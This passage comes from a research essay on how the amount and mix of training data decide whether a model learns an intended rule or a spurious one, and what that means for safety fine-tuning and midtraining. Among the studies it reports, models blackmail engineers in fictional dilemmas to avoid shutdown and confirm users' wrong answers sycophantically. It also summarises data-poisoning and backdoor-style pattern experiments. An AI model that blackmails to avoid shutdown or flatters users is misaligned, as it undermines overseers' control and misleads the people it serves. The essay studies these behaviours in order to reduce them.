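A larger dataset can also introduce a spurious association that a smaller one lacked. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class, such as the digit zero, and trained networks on the full set of 50,000 or 60,000 images. To measure the association, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points.

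With a strong random pattern spread over the whole image, one to three marked images were enough to produce a clear association. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed. On the digits, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for all the networks, even those trained on thousands of marked images. When the researchers added the pattern to test images from the other classes, accuracy began to fall more steeply at around 10 to 100 marked training images. Some of the loss on these images comes from the pattern itself, since it also reduced the accuracy of networks that had never seen it in training.

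Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with natural photographs. They removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, adding ten such images to tens of thousands of others made the network significantly more likely to predict that object for other scenes with the same setting. In the experiments with added patterns, weight decay and random input noise weakened the associations but didn't remove them.

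These few examples are enough because every marked image belongs to the same class, so nothing in the training set contradicts the rule "this pattern means zero." The network can also learn this rule without losing what it has already learned about digits. The spurious rule applies so rarely that an ordinary test can't detect it.

These experiments changed the composition of the data rather than its quantity, but they suggest how quantity could matter. If one image in 20,000 carries a mark that always goes with the same class, a sample of 5,000 images will probably contain no marked images, while a sample of 60,000 will contain three on average. A model could then learn the association from the larger sample but not from the smaller one. If the mark instead appears equally often in all ten classes, the first three marked images have only a 1% chance of belonging to the same class, and even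 if they do, more data will soon supply counterexamples.

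## What follows for the amount of safety training data?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 disambiguating examples and wants to make the rest of the training set a hundred times larger by adding ambiguous ones, on which the intended and the spurious rule agree. Theories disagree about whether the model would still learn the intended rule. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the answer depends on the number of disambiguating examples, because ambiguous ones don't change the odds between the rules. For a learner that accepts any rule close enough to the best possible score, it depends on the share of disambiguating examples in the training set, as in the theorem Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved about proxy goals.

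These answers can differ widely, as the earlier example with 10% label noise shows. Each disambiguating example added an average of 1.76 nats to the intended rule's score relative to the spurious rule's, so if the spurious rule starts 1,000 nats ahead, 1,000 such examples put the intended rule about 758 nats ahead. The spurious rule matches the label on 10% of disambiguating examples and the intended rule on 90%, so the spurious rule's overall accuracy is lower by 0.8*p*, where *p* is the fraction of examples that are disambiguating.

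| Ambiguous examples | *p* | Intended rule's lead for an ideal learner | Accuracy lost by the spurious rule | A learner that accepts a loss of up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 10% | 758 nats | 8% | Has to give up the spurious rule |
| 99,000 | 1% | 758 nats | 0.8% | Can keep the spurious rule |
| 999,000 | 0.1% | 758 nats | 0.08% | Can keep the spurious rule |

An experimenter could test the two theories by building these datasets, keeping the number of disambiguating examples fixed while adding more of the other data. If the model follows the intended rule at every dataset size, the number of disambiguating examples determines which rule it learns. If it returns to the spurious rule as *p* falls, diluting those examples with other data does harm.

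As in other tests of quantity, the experimenter has to hold either passes over the data or updates constant. With the same number of updates, the model sees each disambiguating example a hundredth as often in the largest dataset as in the smallest. Running both versions would show whether the ambiguous data itself does harm or only takes up training time.

The result would affect how many disambiguating examples a larger dataset needs. In this example, if the number of these examples determines which rule the model learns, about 570 are enough for a dataset of any size. If their share of the data determines it, they have to make up 2.5% of the dataset, or 25,000 examples in a dataset of a million.

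For an ideal learner that learns weights, ambiguous data still slightly favours the rule with the smaller learning coefficient. If the intended rule's coefficient is larger by 10, each tenfold increase in the dataset lowers that rule's log-odds by about 23 nats. Another 13 disambiguating examples would offset this, far fewer than the other theory requires.

### Throwing away ambiguous images

Researchers who study image classifiers have run the reverse experiment, keeping the disambiguating images and discarding ambiguous ones. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) calls this subsampling. Subsampling keeps the whole minority group, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, and cuts the majority group to the same size. The number of disambiguating images stays the same, but their share rises to half.

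On all three datasets, larger networks trained this way made fewer errors on the group where they did worst. On photographs of celebrities, a large network's error rate was 15.1% on its worst group and 11.1% on average. A smaller network trained on all the photographs, with extra weight on the minority ones, had nearly the same average error rate (11.3%) but a rate of 25.6% on its worst group.

Giving some examples extra weight worked less well than removing data. Larger networks trained with the extra weight did worse on the worst group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) gives a small example in which a large network follows the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. Weighting can prevent this, but accuracy on the worst group declines as training continues, so the developer has to stop training at the right time.

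These results seem to favour the share, but the majority images may not be strictly ambiguous. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* explains the harm by noting that a network using the intended features would have to memorise many majority images. So the spurious feature fits some of those images better than the intended features do, and each of them is evidence for the spurious rule that an ideal learner would also take into account.

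In the earlier calculation, the intended rule took as much space to store as 2,000 memorised examples, and the shortcut took as much as 500. Suppose there are 2,000 disambiguating examples, which the shortcut has to memorise, and that the intended rule fails on one in every 1,000 of the other examples and has to memorise those failures. The shortcut then needs the space of 2,500 examples, and the intended rule needs 2,000 plus one for every 1,000 other examples. Once there are more than 500,000 other examples, the shortcut needs less space. If the intended rule had no exceptions, it would need less space than the shortcut however many other examples there were.

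Discarding data doesn't always help, either. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data lowers the worst group's error in some settings where the data has tails, as in a normal distribution, but makes no difference where the data has no tails. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) studies a regression model in which each group has its own rule. It finds that discarding majority data usually helps the minority, but hurts it when both groups' rules are the same, because the discarded examples would have helped the model learn that rule. Similarly, levels of the coin game with the coin at the right-hand end can still teach an agent to jump.

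### A language model that rejects true facts

The nearest equivalent in language models comes from post-training, which turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, whose developers at the research institute Ai2 have published all its training data. About 250 of the training prompts are questions about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers reject the claim. The finished model also rejected true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

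The 250 examples are ambiguous because they fit both the intended rule, "reject false claims", and a spurious one, "reject any claim in this format". Questions about real inventors, with correct answers, are disambiguating because they fit only the intended rule. Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of each kind of example without changing the kinds. Adding disambiguating examples made the models reject true facts less often, as both theories predict. Removing ambiguous examples had the same effect, which we would not expect from an ideal learner choosing between these two rules.

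The ambiguous examples probably strengthened the spurious rule itself, rather than first teaching the model to reject claims at all, because the models rejected false claims more than 90% of the time in every condition. The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users, and leaving out that whole set lowered the general rate of rejection.

In a second experiment, even an ideal learner would respond to the share of examples with a particular ending. Over 100,000 examples in Tülu 3's data pair a two-part maths problem with a solution, and 93% of these solutions end with a phrase expressing hope that the answer is correct. When Murray and colleagues varied the number of examples with and without this phrase, the model's use of it changed with both numbers. If solutions to similar problems end differently, the best prediction is to use each ending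 as often as it occurs in the data. The same applies to habits such as adding a warning or asking a follow-up question, when nothing in the prompt indicates which response is right.

Examples can be a tiny share of all the training data and still be all of the data on their subject. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training prompts (0.02%) teach it about its identity, yet the model sometimes told users that Ai2 had made other companies' models. The other prompts barely diluted this lesson because none of them were about who made a model. More generally, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a near-constant number of harmful documents affects models of different sizes. We might therefore expect unrelated data to do little harm, and ambiguous data that resembles the disambiguating examples to do more.

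Unrelated data can keep a model from learning other data when the model has too little capacity for both. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mix of 320,000 invented biographies and ordinary web text. The model learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even when training ran sixteen times longer and each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

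Gu and colleagues argue that a small model stores whatever reduces its total loss most per unit of capacity, so it leaves out facts that appear too rarely. Larger models have room for rarer facts, so the critical share falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues also got a model to memorise more biographies by discarding some at random, because the remaining ones then appeared more often.

A simple behavioural rule takes far less capacity to store than 320,000 biographies, so limited capacity is unlikely to stop a large model from learning it. Capacity could matter for an intended rule with many exceptions, which is more like a list of facts. It could also matter in small-scale tests, since a small model may not learn from safety data that a larger one would.

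### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

Developers usually teach safe behaviour by fine-tuning a model on conversations in which an assistant behaves well. These conversations often don't establish why the assistant behaved that way. Anthropic has tried to teach the model the reasons beforehand through *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), the midtraining data consists of synthetic documents that discuss the model's "spec", a description of how the model should behave and why.

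The clearest demonstration comes from Li and colleagues, who trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents explaining the same set of preferences. One copy's documents attributed them to a taste for affordable things, and the other's to a taste for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning data fit both values, so the earlier documents determined which one each model adopted. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that sentences the network only had to repeat determined how it formed questions.

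*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models from across the industry have sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Li and colleagues also tried their method in similar tests. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 54% to 7% in another. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning lowered the rates in the same two models to 48% and 14%.

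The most useful evidence on data quantity comes from runs in which Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and kept the midtraining data at 41 million tokens. These runs vary quantity while keeping the kind of content fixed, although larger datasets normally also bring more updates. Models with midtraining did better at every size. With midtraining, the first model needed about 40 times fewer fine-tuning examples to match its performance without midtraining. The second needed 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These reductions don't account for the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents.

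With enough examples that included reasoning, the second model took almost no harmful actions even without midtraining, so the test could no longer show a difference between the two methods. Each point on the curves comes from a single training run and averages over several tests, so the curves can't show whether individual models switched suddenly between rules.

OpenAI found weaker effects with a different kind of document. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used stories, mock news articles and similar texts in which an AI chooses either a safe or a harmful action. These documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about good behaviour (about 340 million tokens), trained a second on the same amount about bad behaviour, and skipped this stage for a third. All three models were similar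 to OpenAI's o4-mini, and all then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

The models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, and the one trained on good behaviour scored highest. On conversations further from the documents, the two models with extra midtraining scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. The three models' average scores didn't differ significantly on tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI varied the content and kept the quantity the same, so the experiment doesn't show how much data this kind of training needs.

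OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That is possible, since Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion in their main runs. But they also got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of training, a stage where their main runs used about 500 million tokens. That amount is similar to OpenAI's, so the type of test and the later reasoning training may explain more of the difference in results. Runs with 100 million, 340 million and a billion tokens of the same documents would help show whether 340 million was too few.

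### Small sets of corrective examples

Developers may also try to correct a bad lesson by adding a few good examples to the data that teaches it. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in 2025 by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training tends to make a model behave badly on other subjects too, and the researchers tried to confine the change to medicine. The medical advice stood in for any training data that is useful in one setting and harmful outside it.

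Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, less than a quarter of the training data, did not prevent the wider bad behaviour. The model learned to answer the added examples well without becoming safe in general. Giving these examples enough extra weight to prevent the bad behaviour made the model worse at what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The best trade-off came from penalising changes to the model's predictions on the 300 examples.

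A share of up to 25% is far above the 10% that was enough in the hardest of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes. But the comparison is loose, because a disambiguating level shows exactly where the agent's rule fails, whereas a safety example, such as a polite answer to an unrelated question, may fit both "behave well everywhere" and "behave badly about medicine and a few similar things".

Azarbal and colleagues saw the same limit in a simpler task. They taught a small model to assign colours to points according to an accompanying word, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. The model lost the original rule for every other category of word. Adding examples with one word from another category mostly restored the rule for that word alone. Adding 20 examples of each of five words from a single other category also improved accuracy in categories the extra data didn't cover.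 The larger set was also more varied, so the improvement may have come from the variety of words rather than the number of examples.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) instead varied the share of misleading data, so that either 10% or 90% of the training examples linked correct answers to an irrelevant feature, such as a date or a particular word. The tasks were answering questions about a document, solving maths problems and following precise instructions. Some models were trained to imitate good answers, and others to learn which answers people should prefer. Raising the share had mixed effects across tasks and training methods. The comparison did not vary dataset size, so we can't tell whether a larger sample at 90% would have supplied enough counterexamples.

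### Can more ambiguous demonstrations help?

More demonstrations that fit both rules shouldn't help, and in another of Azarbal and colleagues' experiments, they did harm. The researchers trained a small version of Google's Gemma on problems about greatest common divisors. In some prompts, the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was never wrong, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer" fit the data equally well, and *p* was zero.

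After training, the model was better at maths but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, even to questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The effect also appeared, more weakly, with capital cities and medical advice. Azarbal and colleagues then added examples in which the assistant rejected wrong claims about capitals, but the problem with greatest common divisors shrank only when the corrections were about that subject. They didn't vary the number of ambiguous examples, so their results don't show whether the harm grows with that number.

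Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar mistake with Gemini 3 Flash. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the researchers wrote conversations in which it did so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was sensible, but the set as a whole fitted "always ask" just as well as the intended rule.

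Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with this kind of failure. An ordinary question with a direct answer helps distinguish the intended rule from the alternatives here, and developers already have many such examples. The easiest way to make a safety dataset less ambiguous may be to include cases that don't call for the safe behaviour. Google DeepMind did not report how the results depended on the amount of data.

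Ambiguous data does seem to help in at least one case. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on sequences that followed abstract rules, and varied how reliably each token's identity predicted its role in the rule. When identity always predicted role, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed on test sequences that reversed the roles, but models with a larger vocabulary succeeded, even though every training example fit the shortcut of inferring a token's role from its identity.

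The shortcut in this experiment has to store a role for each token, so it probably takes more information to store as the vocabulary grows, while the rule stays the same. "Go right" stores nothing about individual levels, so we wouldn't expect more variety among ambiguous levels to have the same effect on it. The experiment also changed the variety of the data, so it doesn't show that more sequences from the small vocabulary would have helped.

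Li and colleagues' fine-tuning runs are harder to classify. If the conversations had been fully ambiguous, 80,000 of them should have been no better than 1,250, yet models trained on many conversations with written reasoning almost stopped taking harmful actions. This is likely because the model also learns to produce the reasoning. Two values can lead to the same action but seldom to the same explanation of it, so an example whose action fits both values can still contain reasoning that fits only one.

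### From one dataset size to the next

A flat curve at small scale doesn't rule out a later switch, but it's no reason to expect one either. With a prior gap of 2,000 nats and *p* at 1%, the ideal learner described earlier would follow the spurious rule every time over the range that Li and colleagues used, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, and would switch only near 114,000. In contrast, the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' small model stayed near zero through sixteen times as much training.

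Varying *p* at several small dataset sizes gives more information than a single curve. For each size, the developer finds the value of *p* at which the model adopts the intended rule. In the example, the ideal learner needs 1,138 disambiguating examples regardless of the total number of examples. The table compares it with a learner that needs a fixed share of disambiguating examples, assuming that both need the same number when the total is 10,000.

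| Examples in all | Critical *p* if the number decides | Critical *p* if the share decides |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 30,000 | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11% | 11.4% |

The first three rows would be practical to test in many settings, and their predictions already differ tenfold. Extrapolating to a million examples gives a requirement of either 1,138 or 114,000 disambiguating examples. A real model's requirement could fall anywhere in between, or the trend could change with size, so the prediction for a million would still need checking. None of the post-training studies reported a critical *p* at more than one dataset size.

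Passing a test at one dataset size also doesn't guarantee passing it at a larger one. In the earlier example with three rules, where the labelling mistakes are predictable, a model can follow the intended rule at 150,000 examples and copy the labeller at 250,000. Murray and colleagues' models rejected more true facts as their training data included more rejected false claims, even though all the labels were correct. A developer who tested only a model trained on a smaller dataset would have underestimated the problem.

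Results can change with the size of the model as well as the size of the dataset. Gu and colleagues warn that tests on small models may be little or no guide to how larger ones learn from a small part of the data. All three versions of Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, had learned accidental patterns. The smallest was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size.

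A model can also pass a safety test while having learned a habit that the test doesn't measure. Google DeepMind removed the training conversations in which the assistant opened by validating the user's feelings, suspecting that they encouraged the model to agree with delusions. The retrained model opened this way in 20% of answers instead of 26%, but its score on the delusion test hardly changed. The model had learned a habit from the data that this test didn't detect. Repeating the test on a model trained on more data wouldn't detect it either, so developers need tests for the particular spurious rules that their data allows.

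### Do thresholds apply to pretrained models?

Most calculated thresholds in this field come from networks that start with random weights. A language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet when safety training begins, and it may start with a strong bias toward one rule. Its critical dataset size could then be far from any estimate based on theory or small networks.

Tice and colleagues give direct evidence that such preferences exist and that data can shift them. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the content about AI. A model trained on the ordinary mixture chose the harmful action in 45% of multiple-choice dilemmas. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, which made up roughly 1% of the data, reduced that rate to 9%. On dilemmas the researchers had written no documents for, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

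| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Harmful choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% documents on harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted through a lot of later training. All the models were trained on the same 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and then on 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the safety data was about misuse and toxic language, but the dilemmas were about deception and seeking power. Even 150,000 examples may therefore have included few that distinguished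 between the rules a model could learn for such cases.

The theory is still useful when a model has a strong starting preference, though the preference changes the threshold. As with RoBERTa, we can treat pretraining as a change in the ideal learner's prior gap *B*, and the number of disambiguating examples needed is proportional to that gap. Li and colleagues' models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples after midtraining. If the formula applied exactly, midtraining would have closed between 90% and 98% of the gap. A developer can estimate the critical size for a particular pretrained model by varying the number of disambiguating examples, but can't take it from results for a maze or a perceptron.

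This reply works best if the preference is a fixed head start, which it may not be. Gradient descent starts from the pretrained weights, so a model could get stuck near a rule that an ideal learner would abandon. Developers can't easily check this by restarting from random weights, as experimenters do with small networks, because pretraining takes so much compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips. Fine-tuning several pretrained checkpoints with different starting preferences would take less compute. If they all adopt the intended rule after enough disambiguating examples, the preference only delays the switch. If some never do, more of the same data is unlikely to help those models.
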